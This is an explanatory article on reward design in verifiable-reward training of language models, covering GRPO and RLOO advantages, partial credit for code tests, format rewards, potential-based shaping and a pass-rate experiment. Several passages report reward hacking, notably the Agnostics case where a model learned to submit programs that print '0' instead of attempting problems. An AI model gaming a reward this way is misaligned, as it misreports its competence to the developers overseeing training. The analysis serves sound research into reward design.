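# Reward shaping in verifiable-reward training of language models: partial credit, format rules and curricula

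## How a checkable answer becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program scores each one, and the training algorithm makes answers like the correct ones more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics, programming and logic. After OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, RLVR became the standard way to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

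Anyone setting up verifiable-reward training must decide whether a partly correct answer receives any reward, how strictly the output must follow a prescribed format, and which problems the model should train on as it improves. Each choice changes the inputs to one short calculation, which runs thousands of times during training. Most controlled experiments on these choices use models that are small by current standards, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

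### One training step

A training step begins with a problem that has a reference answer or a set of tests. The current model writes, say, eight complete answers, called *rollouts*, which together form a *group*. Because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, the rollouts differ, and some may be right and others wrong.

A *verifier*, an ordinary and often short program, then scores each rollout. Lambert's textbook chapter on the method, *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of a model asked to add the primes below 20. The model writes its result inside a box command from mathematical typesetting, a simple pattern search extracts the 77, and the verifier compares it with the stored answer. For a programming task, the verifier runs the model's code against unit tests, small checks such as whether a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the input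 10. Under a *binary reward*, a fully correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a program that fails one test in ten scores the same as one that does not run. Some setups instead reward the share of tests passed. Lambert, who helped coin the name RLVR, recalls that the team first meant to call it reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards. But many different programs can pass the same unit test, so there need not be a single true answer.

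Next, the algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage*, a number for how much better or worse the rollout did than its group. Last comes the update. In the simplified form given by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, the model's parameters move in the direction

(1/G) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | q)

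where q is the problem, G the number of rollouts, yᵢ the i-th rollout, Aᵢ its advantage, and π(yᵢ | q) the probability that the current model writes exactly that rollout. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the change in parameters that makes the rollout more probable. A positive advantage therefore pushes the model towards producing that answer again, a negative one pushes it away, and the size of the advantage sets how hard. Full versions of the algorithm also limit how far one update can go, and many add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then takes the next problems and the cycle starts over.

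The verifier checks only the final answer, but the advantage applies to every token that led up to it, so the update also reinforces mistakes within a solution that ends correctly. Wen and colleagues prove that the update still favours sound reasoning on average, provided that the groups are large and mixed and that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. This last assumption is mild, though the margin shrinks for multiple-choice questions, where a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

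### Two formulas for the advantage

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The usual algorithm before it, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

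That first use was on school and competition mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model generated 64 answers per question, and a reward model, a neural network trained to estimate how good an answer is, still scored them.

REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, compares each rollout only with the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (mean reward of the other G − 1 rollouts)

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applies the leave-one-out formula to training on human preferences and credits it to 2019 work by Kool and colleagues. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise. With raw rewards of 1 and 0, the size of each update would depend heavily on how many correct rollouts the model happened to draw. Leaving a rollout's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, meaning the update still points in the right direction on average.

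The RLOO advantage is the reward minus the full group mean, multiplied by a constant factor of G/(G − 1), which is 8/7 for a group of eight. The two algorithms differ mainly in that GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Take a group of eight with two correct rollouts and six wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Under GRPO each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Under RLOO a correct rollout faces seven others of which one is correct, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7, about 0.86. A wrong rollout faces two correct ones and gets −2/7, about −0.29. Either way the eight advantages add up to zero. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

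| Correct rollouts | GRPO, each correct | GRPO, each wrong | RLOO, each correct | RLOO, each wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.14 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

(Some code divides by G − 1 rather than G when it computes the standard deviation. The GRPO figures for two correct rollouts then become 1.62 and −0.54, which changes nothing of substance.)

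GRPO gives rare successes a large weight. With binary rewards, a correct rollout's weight is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts, so it is largest when a hard problem yields only one correct rollout in the group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the weight is just as large when that rollout was a lucky guess. RLOO also gives rare successes more weight, but the effect is smaller.

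### Groups that produce no update

The first and last rows of the table matter most for what follows. If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward is 0 and the mean is 0, so every advantage is 0. If all eight are correct, every advantage is 1 − 1, which is also 0. The model learns nothing from such a *uniform* group, whether the problem is far too hard or already mastered. It can learn which answers to prefer only from a *mixed* group, in which the rewards differ. (A uniform group also has a standard deviation of zero, so GRPO would divide zero by zero if programmers didn't add a small constant to the denominator. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, lists these groups among the common silent bugs.) If the recipe includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, that penalty still acts, but it carries no information about the problem.

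Uniform groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p and the rollouts are independent, the chance that a group of G rollouts is uniform is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, this is about 10% at p = 0.25, and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) gives 43% at p = 0.9. The same paper notes that a uniform group takes as much compute to generate and check as any other. Generating rollouts is a major part of the cost of training, according to *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026). *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a bad case in which 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training.

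How much this hurts the final model is less clear. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares checkpoints of two GRPO variants and finds that those with a higher share of all-wrong groups tend to perform worse. But weaker models fail more problems anyway, so the correlation does not show that the lack of signal from these groups held them back.

### The reward in DeepSeek-R1

The reward that most later work starts from is the one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples first. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The reward was a sum of two parts with equal weight:

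reward = accuracy + format

Rules determined the accuracy part of the reward. For mathematics, a final answer scored 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For competition programming, the verifier ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The format part rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning between start and end tags. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, the model's accuracy with a single answer per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

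DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to *reward hacking* in large-scale training, where the model being trained finds outputs that the reward model scores highly but that aren't good. Retraining the reward model also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. In a later stage, DeepSeek did use learned preference rewards to make R1 more helpful in general conversation, where no verifier exists. It used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

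Not all other teams copied the format reward. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 replications, of which eight reward accuracy and format, five reward accuracy alone, and two reward accuracy and length.

### One difficulty behind three choices

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group give a wrong answer, but five use the required tags and three do not. With an accuracy reward alone, all eight get the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. If a format reward of 1 is added for using the tags, the rewards differ. Under GRPO, the five tagged answers then get an advantage of about 0.77 each, and the update makes them more probable, including their wrong mathematics. The model may well need to learn the tags, but this signal comes from formatting, not from solving the problem.

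A strict reward is hard to satisfy by accident, but it is sparse and leaves many groups without a training signal. A looser reward gives more groups a signal, but the model may learn to earn it in unintended ways. Partial credit adds signal by ranking wrong answers against one another, and it works only as well as the ranking tracks progress towards a correct solution. A bonus for format can reward appearance alone, as in the example, while a *format gate*, which counts an answer as correct only if it also has the required format, gives some correct answers zero reward and makes the signal sparser still. A *curriculum*, meaning any rule that picks or orders problems by difficulty, can keep the reward strict and select problems on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. However, somebody has to find those problems, and they change as the model improves.

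### What counts as an improvement

Results in this field usually come as *pass@1*, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, or as *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since nobody knows p exactly, and plugging in an estimate gives a biased result, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

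pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct answer. The two measures can be far apart. One of their example problems had a success rate of 0.005 for a 12-billion-parameter model, which works out to a pass@100 of about 39%. Pass@k also has a direct meaning for training: with binary rewards and groups of eight, pass@8 is the chance that a group contains anything to reinforce.

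RLVR improves pass@1, but whether it improves pass@k at large k is disputed. Wen and colleagues recount a finding by Yue and colleagues that base models, given enough attempts, catch up with their trained versions and overtake them. This suggests that training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's correct answers come from bad reasoning. When they counted an answer only if an 8-billion-parameter model also rated its reasoning as correct, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base on mathematics for every k up to 1,024. That result depends on the reliability of the smaller model's ratings, which they confirmed by hand.

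There is a further distinction, between how fast a model learns and how good it ends up. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, make it precise by fitting a curve to accuracy on held-out problems:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R(C) is the accuracy at that point, and R₀ is the accuracy at the start. A is the final accuracy that the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which half the total gain has been reached, and B sets how steep the climb is. B and C_mid together describe learning speed. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, with most comparisons on an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. It places curricula and advantage normalization among the choices that mainly change learning speed.

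An early lead can also mislead, since smaller batches in the same experiments looked better at first but fell behind as compute grew. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* finds that a disproportionate part of the accuracy gain comes early in training. A run that stops there can show that one reward raises accuracy faster, but not whether another would have overtaken it. Even long runs have limited precision. When Khatri and colleagues repeated one recipe three times, their margin of error for the accuracy ceiling was 0.02, or two percentage points.

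## Ways of giving partial credit and what each does to the update

Partial credit gives some wrong answers a reward between 0 and 1. The reward designer has to decide what counts as progress and how much reward each step earns. Because advantages are computed relative to the group, raising the reward of one wrong answer also changes the advantages of the other answers in the group.

### Counting and weighting tests

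For programming, the simplest graded reward is the *pass-rate reward*, the share of unit tests that a program passes. With K tests, and with sₖ equal to 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it fails,

pass-rate reward = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

A pass-rate reward produces many different values. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on contest-style problems with groups of 16 rollouts. In the mixed groups, 47% of rollouts scored strictly between 0 and 1, and 77.5% of these groups contained at least three distinct rewards.

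But most tests in a typical suite are easy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of programming problems, before any training. For 53% of the problems, more than nine tests in ten were ones that over 80% of the model's programs already passed. The pass-rate reward is a special case of a weighted sum,

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

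with every weight equal to 1/K. To emphasize hard tests, Wang and colleagues set wₖ = exp(−αρₖ), where ρₖ is the share of the group's programs that pass test k and α controls how steeply the weight falls.

Weights alone may not be enough. Take a problem with 100 tests that 90% of programs pass and 10 tests that 10% pass. With α = 1, an easy test weighs 0.41 and a hard one 0.90, but the easy tests together still outweigh the hard ones by about 41 to 9. Wang and colleagues therefore also divide each weight by an estimate of how many tests have a similar pass rate, which brings the two totals to roughly 0.4 and 0.9. (Tests that every rollout passes do no harm here. They add the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The distortion comes from easy tests that a few rollouts still fail.)

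These weightings were compared by training Qwen3-8B on 7,400 problems, with up to four attempts per problem. On Codeforces contest problems, pass@1 was 31.6% with a binary reward, 29.4% with the pass rate, 35.2% with difficulty weights and 37.6% with the further correction for numbers. Adding a separate binary reward for full correctness raised it to 40.4%. On the hard part of another benchmark, BigCodeBench, however, difficulty weights without the correction did worse than the plain pass rate.

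A designer can also bend the scale. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, run the tests in order, count the k* tests passed before the first failure, and pay

reward = (k*/K)²

One rule squares k*/K, the fraction of tests a program passes, in order, before its first failure. A program that gets halfway earns 0.25, so most of the reward lies in the later tests. The order of the tests matters a great deal, since a program that fails only the first one earns nothing. Qwen3-4B-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained on 4,500 contest problems and on its own attempts at revising its solutions. On LiveCodeBench v5, a benchmark of recent contest problems, it reached 64.2% with a binary reward, 68.2% with k*/K and 70.4% with the square.

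Some rewards give partial credit before a program passes any test. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and 0.6 + 0.4 × (share of tests passed) after that.

### MiMo's olympiad scoring

*MiMo* (2025), a report by the electronics company Xiaomi on a 7-billion-parameter model, borrows its scoring from the International Olympiad in Informatics. The olympiad splits each programming problem into subtasks, and contestants earn points for every subtask they complete. Xiaomi's team approximated these subtasks automatically. They had several models attempt each problem many times, worked out how often the attempts passed each test, and sorted the tests into difficulty levels. Each level carries a number of points, which the team awards in one of two ways:

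- *Soft scheme:* each level's points are split equally among its tests, and a program collects the share for every test it passes.
- *Strict scheme:* a program collects a level's points only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier levels.

Suppose a problem has five easy tests worth 0.3 in total, three medium tests worth 0.3 and two hard tests worth 0.4. Program A passes all the easy tests, two medium ones and one hard one. Program B passes all the easy and medium tests but neither hard one. Both pass eight of the ten tests.

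| | Pass rate | Soft | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Program B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A scores higher under the soft scheme because it passes one hard test, while B scores higher under the strict scheme because it completes a whole level. If the levels correspond to real subtasks, B has arguably learned something more definite. But the levels are based on pass rates, so one level may mix tests of quite different things.

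Xiaomi gives little evidence for the schemes. The team plots both against a baseline without difficulty levels, but gives no figures in the text and does not say which did best. The finished model scored 57.8% on LiveCodeBench v5, up from 52.3% before reinforcement learning. That gain reflects the whole training method, which also skipped uniform groups, dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and used 130,000 mathematics and programming problems. Li and colleagues tested a similar weighting in a controlled comparison and found no consistent advantage over a binary reward.

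### Checklists

Exam questions with several parts allow the same treatment. *StructVRM* (2025), from ByteDance, uses a trained model as the verifier. It marks every blank in an answer 0 or 1, and the reward is

reward = (1/k) × Σ (mean score of sub-question j)

for a question with k sub-questions. ByteDance's team also gives a version that averages over all the blanks at once. The two can differ considerably. If the model gets a one-blank sub-question right and a three-blank one entirely wrong, the first formula pays 0.5 and the second 0.25.

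On the team's own science benchmark, their large in-house model scored 79.2 with this reward and 76.7 without it. The comparison does not isolate partial credit, because the trained verifier also recognizes correct answers phrased differently from the reference.

The main reason to use a checklist is that it makes the update less noisy. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, analyse an idealized task with n sub-problems, where the model solves each one with probability p once it has solved those it depends on. If the model is rewarded only for solving every sub-problem, the update's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). If the reward is the share of sub-problems solved, the ratio shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, under some regularity conditions. At p = 0.8, going from 10 to 40 sub-problems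 would cut the ratio about 28-fold with the all-or-nothing reward and by half with the checklist. However, the signal here is the direction that improves whichever reward is used, so a less noisy update towards a higher checklist score is not necessarily a less noisy update towards fully correct answers.

### Closeness and likelihood

Some answers can be nearly right. A numeric estimate might earn

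reward = max(0, 1 − |answer − reference| / |reference|)

and a model that draws a box around an object in a picture can earn the *intersection over union*, the area that its box shares with the correct one, divided by the area that the two boxes cover together.

Rewarding closeness suits measurement tasks better than exact mathematics. In the earlier example, the sum of the primes below 20 is 77. If a model leaves out the 2, it answers 75 and earns 0.97 under the formula above. If it leaves out the 19, it answers 58 and earns 0.75, although it has made the same kind of mistake.

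When answers are phrases, an exact match is often too strict, and several teams use the model's own probabilities as a score. In *RLPR* (2025), the training program keeps the model's reasoning, replaces its answer with the reference answer, and looks up the probability the model gives each reference token. The reward is the mean of these probabilities. The RLPR team preferred the mean to a length-adjusted product because one unlikely word, such as a synonym, can sharply lower the product. For token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the mean is 0.60 and the length-adjusted product is 0.20. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the logarithm of the full product. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) measures how likely the model is to produce the reference answer after giving its own.

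These formulas are not interchangeable. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) writes the binary objective as two random draws, first the reasoning and then the answer. If only one string counts as correct, the probability of that string given the reasoning equals the average binary reward that the reasoning would earn over many sampled answers. Used as a reward, this plain probability ranks ways of reasoning just as the binary reward does, with less noise.

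If the reward is the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, it no longer always favors the more accurate reasoning. One kind of reasoning might always give the correct answer a probability of 0.3, while another gives it 0.9 half the time and 0.01 otherwise. The second is right more often, 45.5% of the time against 30%, but its average log-probability is lower (−2.36 against −1.20).

### The arithmetic in one group

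Suppose a group of four programs passes 0, 5, 8 and 10 of 10 tests. The binary rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The pass-rate rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with a mean of 0.575 and a standard deviation of about 0.377. The formulas for GRPO and RLOO give these advantages:

| Tests passed | GRPO, binary | GRPO, pass rate | RLOO, binary | RLOO, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.58 | −1.53 | −0.33 | −0.77 |
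| 5 | −0.58 | −0.20 | −0.33 | −0.10 |
| 8 | −0.58 | +0.60 | −0.33 | +0.30 |
| 10 | +1.73 | +1.13 | +1.00 | +0.57 |

The update makes the 8-of-10 program less probable under the binary reward but more probable under the pass-rate reward, which also reinforces the fully correct program less. The sign depends on whether the program passes more or fewer tests than the group average, here 5.75. If the other three programs in the group passed every test, the 8-of-10 program would get an advantage of −1.73 under GRPO, the same as with a binary reward.

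Squaring the pass rate moves some of the weight back to the correct program. In the original group, the 8-of-10 program's GRPO advantage falls from 0.60 to 0.44, and the correct program's rises from 1.13 to 1.39.

If the group has a second program that passes 8 tests in place of the correct one, all four binary rewards are 0 and there is no update. The pass-rate rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, which give GRPO advantages of −1.61, −0.08, +0.84 and +0.84. The model then learns from a problem it never solved, but the update makes it more likely to write the two programs that pass 8 tests, both of which are wrong.

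RLOO gives advantages with the same signs, but the two algorithms give very different sizes when rewards are close together. Suppose the four programs pass 7, 8, 8 and 8 tests. GRPO divides by a standard deviation of only 0.043, so a difference of one test produces advantages of −1.73 and +0.58, the same as for one wrong and three correct programs under a binary reward. RLOO gives −0.10 and +0.03, a tenth of what it would give in that binary case. Li and colleagues suggest this amplification as one reason the pass-rate reward sped up early learning more under GRPO than under RLOO in their experiments.

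Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the overall scale of a reward also doesn't affect its advantages. If all the programs in a group run and print something, the *SecureCodeRL* formula only shrinks and shifts the pass rate, so the GRPO advantages are the same as with the plain pass rate. Under RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, they would be 40% as large as with the plain pass rate.

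### When partial credit changes which behaviour is best

The comparison so far has been between single programs. Over many steps, training reinforces some ways of answering more than others, and partial credit can change the goal of that training.

In a real example from Li and colleagues, the task is to build a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. One program multiplies the whole grid into a single huge integer and then divides, and it passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. Another program is closer to the intended solution but passes fewer tests because of a logical error. The pass-rate reward reinforces the slow program and suppresses the one that needs only a small repair.

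They checked how common this is in 392 groups from early in a pass-rate run, none of which contained a fully correct program. They had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failures into near misses and programs with an unproductive approach. In 225 of the groups (57%), at least one unproductive program had a positive advantage while at least one near miss had a negative one. The percentage is approximate because the labels are DeepSeek-R1's judgements.

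Suppose then that a model can settle on one of two methods. The first always passes 84% of the tests and never all of them. The second is fully right half the time and passes 20% of the tests otherwise. The average rewards are:

| | Binary | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes 84% | 0 | 0.84 |
| Fully right half the time, otherwise 20% | 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60 |

A model that maximizes the pass rate will settle on the method that never solves the problem. The other method would have to be fully right more than 80% of the time to earn a higher pass rate. Squaring the pass rate lowers that threshold only to about 69%. Adding the binary reward to the pass rate works better in this example, since the method that never solves the problem then scores 0.84 and the other scores 1.10.

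The conflict disappears if the model can learn a policy (a way of choosing what to write next) that always reaches the correct answer, because the graded reward and the binary reward then have the same best policies. Fu, Frans and colleagues prove this for a reward that counts how many milestones of a reference solution a rollout reaches. A rollout that reaches the final answer gets credit for every milestone, even if it took another route. The same argument covers the pass rate, because only a fully correct program earns the maximum of 1. The guarantee does not hold if the model can't learn such a policy, and a small model is usually far from certain success on hard problems.

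Partial credit that is easy to earn can teach a model to collect it without attempting the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on contest problems in the programming language Lua, with a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0.2 for one that ran without an error but gave wrong output. The model learned to announce a "draft" and submit a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing "0". It ended up worse at Lua than the same model trained on Fortran.

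A program that only prints "0" always gets the 0.2 reward for running without crashing. Suppose a real attempt succeeds with probability p and half of the failed attempts crash. Its average reward is p + (1 − p) × 0.5 × 0.2, which is less than 0.2 when p is below about 11%. On the hardest problems, where partial credit should help most, the model therefore gets more reward on average by printing "0" than by trying to solve the problem.

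### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

Reinforcement-learning researchers ran into this difficulty long before language models. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that early learners with added rewards often kept returning to the same rewarded spot, because they were rewarded for arriving and not penalized for leaving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

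Their rule uses *states*. For a language model, a state is the problem plus the text written so far, and each new token leads from a state s to the next state s′. The designer picks any function Φ, called the *potential*, that scores how promising a state is, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

at every step. Here γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and setting it to 1 (no discount) keeps the arithmetic simple. Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus and moving back costs the same amount, so going in circles gains nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that this *potential-based shaping* leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change it, unless one assumes more about the task.

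Grześ adds a condition for tasks that end. If a rollout has N steps, each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum collapses to

total reward = original reward + Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) depends only on the problem, so it can't affect which behaviour is best, but the final potential Φ(s_N) can because it depends on what the model wrote. In Grześ's counterexample, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With a starting potential of 0, the totals are 110 and 1,000, so shaping favours the ending with no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops fixes this. *HarnessMDP* (2026) states that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, shaping then lowers the expected reward of every policy by the same constant.

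Now let Φ be the share of tests that the program written so far would pass. For a program that ends at 8 of 10, the shaping rewards add up to 0.8 along the way, and 0.8 is subtracted at the end, for a total of 0. For a correct program, the shaping adds 1 and subtracts 1, leaving the original reward of 1. The totals therefore equal the binary rewards, so the rollouts in the group that passed 0, 5, 8 and 8 tests again all score 0 and produce no update. Potential-based shaping has no effect on GRPO or RLOO when they give each rollout a single advantage based on its total reward. It can help only if the algorithm credits separate parts of a rollout.

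If the program keeps its 0.8, that 0.8 becomes a bonus for a partly correct final answer. The guarantee does not cover this bonus because the final potential never returns to zero. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), giving a milestone bonus only once stops a learner from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which rollout scores higher.

Fu, Frans and colleagues describe their milestone reward as matching potential-based shaping at every step before the end, except that a failed rollout keeps the credit it has collected. This retained credit gives the model something to learn from when every rollout in a group fails, but it can also reward the wrong behaviour.

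## Binary and graded rewards compared in training

Only training runs can show whether the extra signal from partial credit outweighs the risk of rewarding the wrong behaviour. In the most careful comparison so far, Li and colleagues trained the same models on programming tasks, once with a binary reward and once with the pass rate as the reward, and kept every other setting the same.

### The pass-rate experiment

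The training set contained 3,521 Python problems: 2,641 from LeetCodeDataset and 880 from LiveCodeBench. The test set contained 403 newer problems from the same two sources. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, or about 786,000 programs. Training was *on-policy*, meaning that each update used a new batch of rollouts from the current model. The usual limits on update size therefore never applied, so GRPO and RLOO differed only in their advantage formulas.

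Li and colleagues used three models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. Qwen3-4B is a smaller reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model. Their final scores on the test problems, in percent, were:

| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
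| Distilled 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| Distilled 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

On pass@1, the two scores differ by at most 0.3 points in three of the four pairs, and Qwen3-4B scores 2.2 points lower with the pass-rate reward than with the binary one. On pass@16, the pass-rate reward gives lower scores in all four pairs, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

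A two-point difference on 403 problems is only about eight problems. For the distilled model under GRPO, the binary run solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate run missed, and the reverse happened on 8. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, and Khatri and colleagues found a margin of error of about two points when they repeated a recipe. The pass-rate reward lost all four comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single loss, though all four used the same test problems. The pass-rate reward therefore did not raise final accuracy here, and it may have slightly reduced the number of problems the models could solve in 16 attempts.

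Partial credit is mainly meant to help a model learn to solve problems on which it never fully succeeds. There was little sign of this even on the training problems. Both runs of the distilled model solved 2,650 of them at least once, and neither run solved 774. Of the rest, 45 were solved only by the pass-rate run and 52 only by the binary run.

Under GRPO, the distilled model's pass@1 at first rose clearly faster with the pass-rate reward than with the binary reward, but the lead shrank until the two curves met. Under RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Anyone who had stopped the GRPO runs early would have concluded that partial credit was better.

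An obvious remedy is to use partial credit early and drop it later. Li and colleagues tried this with the distilled model under GRPO, using the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the other 512. The model reached 40.6% pass@1 and 57.8% pass@16, about the same as with the binary reward throughout. They also tried giving harder tests more weight, as in MiMo's scheme, and got 40.4% and 55.3%, close to the results with the plain pass rate. These results would fit the idea that partial credit late in training lowers pass@16 somewhat, but again there is only one run of each.

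### Why the denser signal did not help

Nearly half the rollouts in mixed groups earned intermediate rewards, so a shortage of these rewards was not the problem. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates.

They took an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from a pass-rate run and selected problems for which no rollout in the group was fully correct. These are the groups where the binary reward gives no signal and the pass rate is supposed to help. They then had DeepSeek-R1 write solutions and kept the 392 problems for which one of these passed every test. Call that solution y*. For each problem they took one small step of size η along the usual update,

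θ′ = θ + η Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | q)

and measured how the probability of the correct solution changed:

Δ = log π_θ′(y* | q) − log π_θ(y* | q)

The model never trained on y*, which was used only for measurement. If partial credit pushes the model towards correct programs, Δ should be positive.

Δ was close to zero for most problems. To check that the probe could detect anything, Li and colleagues added a reworded version of the correct solution to each group and gave it a reward of 1. Δ was then noticeably more positive with both the pass-rate and binary rewards. This showed that the probe worked, though the increase was unsurprising because the update was raising the probability of nearly the same program.

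A little algebra helps to interpret the result. For a small step,

Δ ≈ η Σ Aᵢ (∇ log π(yᵢ | q) · ∇ log π(y* | q))

The product in brackets measures how much making rollout i more probable also raises the probability of the correct solution. The advantages sum to zero, so Δ would be zero if this product were the same for every rollout. Δ is positive only if programs with higher pass rates tend to have larger products. A value near zero therefore means that, in these groups, a program's pass rate was almost unrelated to whether reinforcing it would help the model write the correct solution.

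Li and colleagues then applied the update from one rollout at a time, for 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some rollouts raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it, and they conclude that these opposing effects cancel out. Opposing effects are expected even under an ideal reward, so only how completely they cancel is evidence against using the pass rate as a reward. Every group with differing rewards has positive and negative advantages, and if reinforcing any sensible program for a problem helps the correct one a little, the negative advantages will lower the correct one's probability.

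To find out why they cancel, Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1's sorting of the failed programs into near misses and unproductive attempts, such as the slow grid program that passes 84% of its tests. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best unproductive program passed more tests than the best near miss.

By the same sorting, the update reinforced an unproductive program while suppressing a near miss in 57.4% of all groups, but this figure depends heavily on the judge and its instructions. When Li and colleagues repeated the sorting with other instructions and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge, the results ranged from 21.5% to 41.9%. The original instructions had included each program's pass rate, and leaving it out was enough to lower DeepSeek-R1's figure to 41.9%. The share of groups in which an unproductive program scored higher than every near miss was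 steadier, at 29% to 37%, so in roughly two-thirds of groups the best near miss scored at least as high as the best unproductive program. Pass rate therefore seems to be a weak but still useful guide to progress.

This account does not explain the early lead. The probe used an early checkpoint, when the pass rate should have been helping most, and found almost no movement towards the correct solution in groups where only the pass rate gives a signal. The lead may have come from groups that already contained a correct program, or the model may have been moving towards correct programs unlike DeepSeek-R1's, which the probe could miss.

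The training result also may not hold for work on a large codebase, because all the problems are Python contest problems, which have short programs and large test suites. Li and colleagues deliberately kept the learning rate and other settings fixed rather than tuning them for each reward. Their version of MiMo's weighting is approximate because Xiaomi did not publish all the details.

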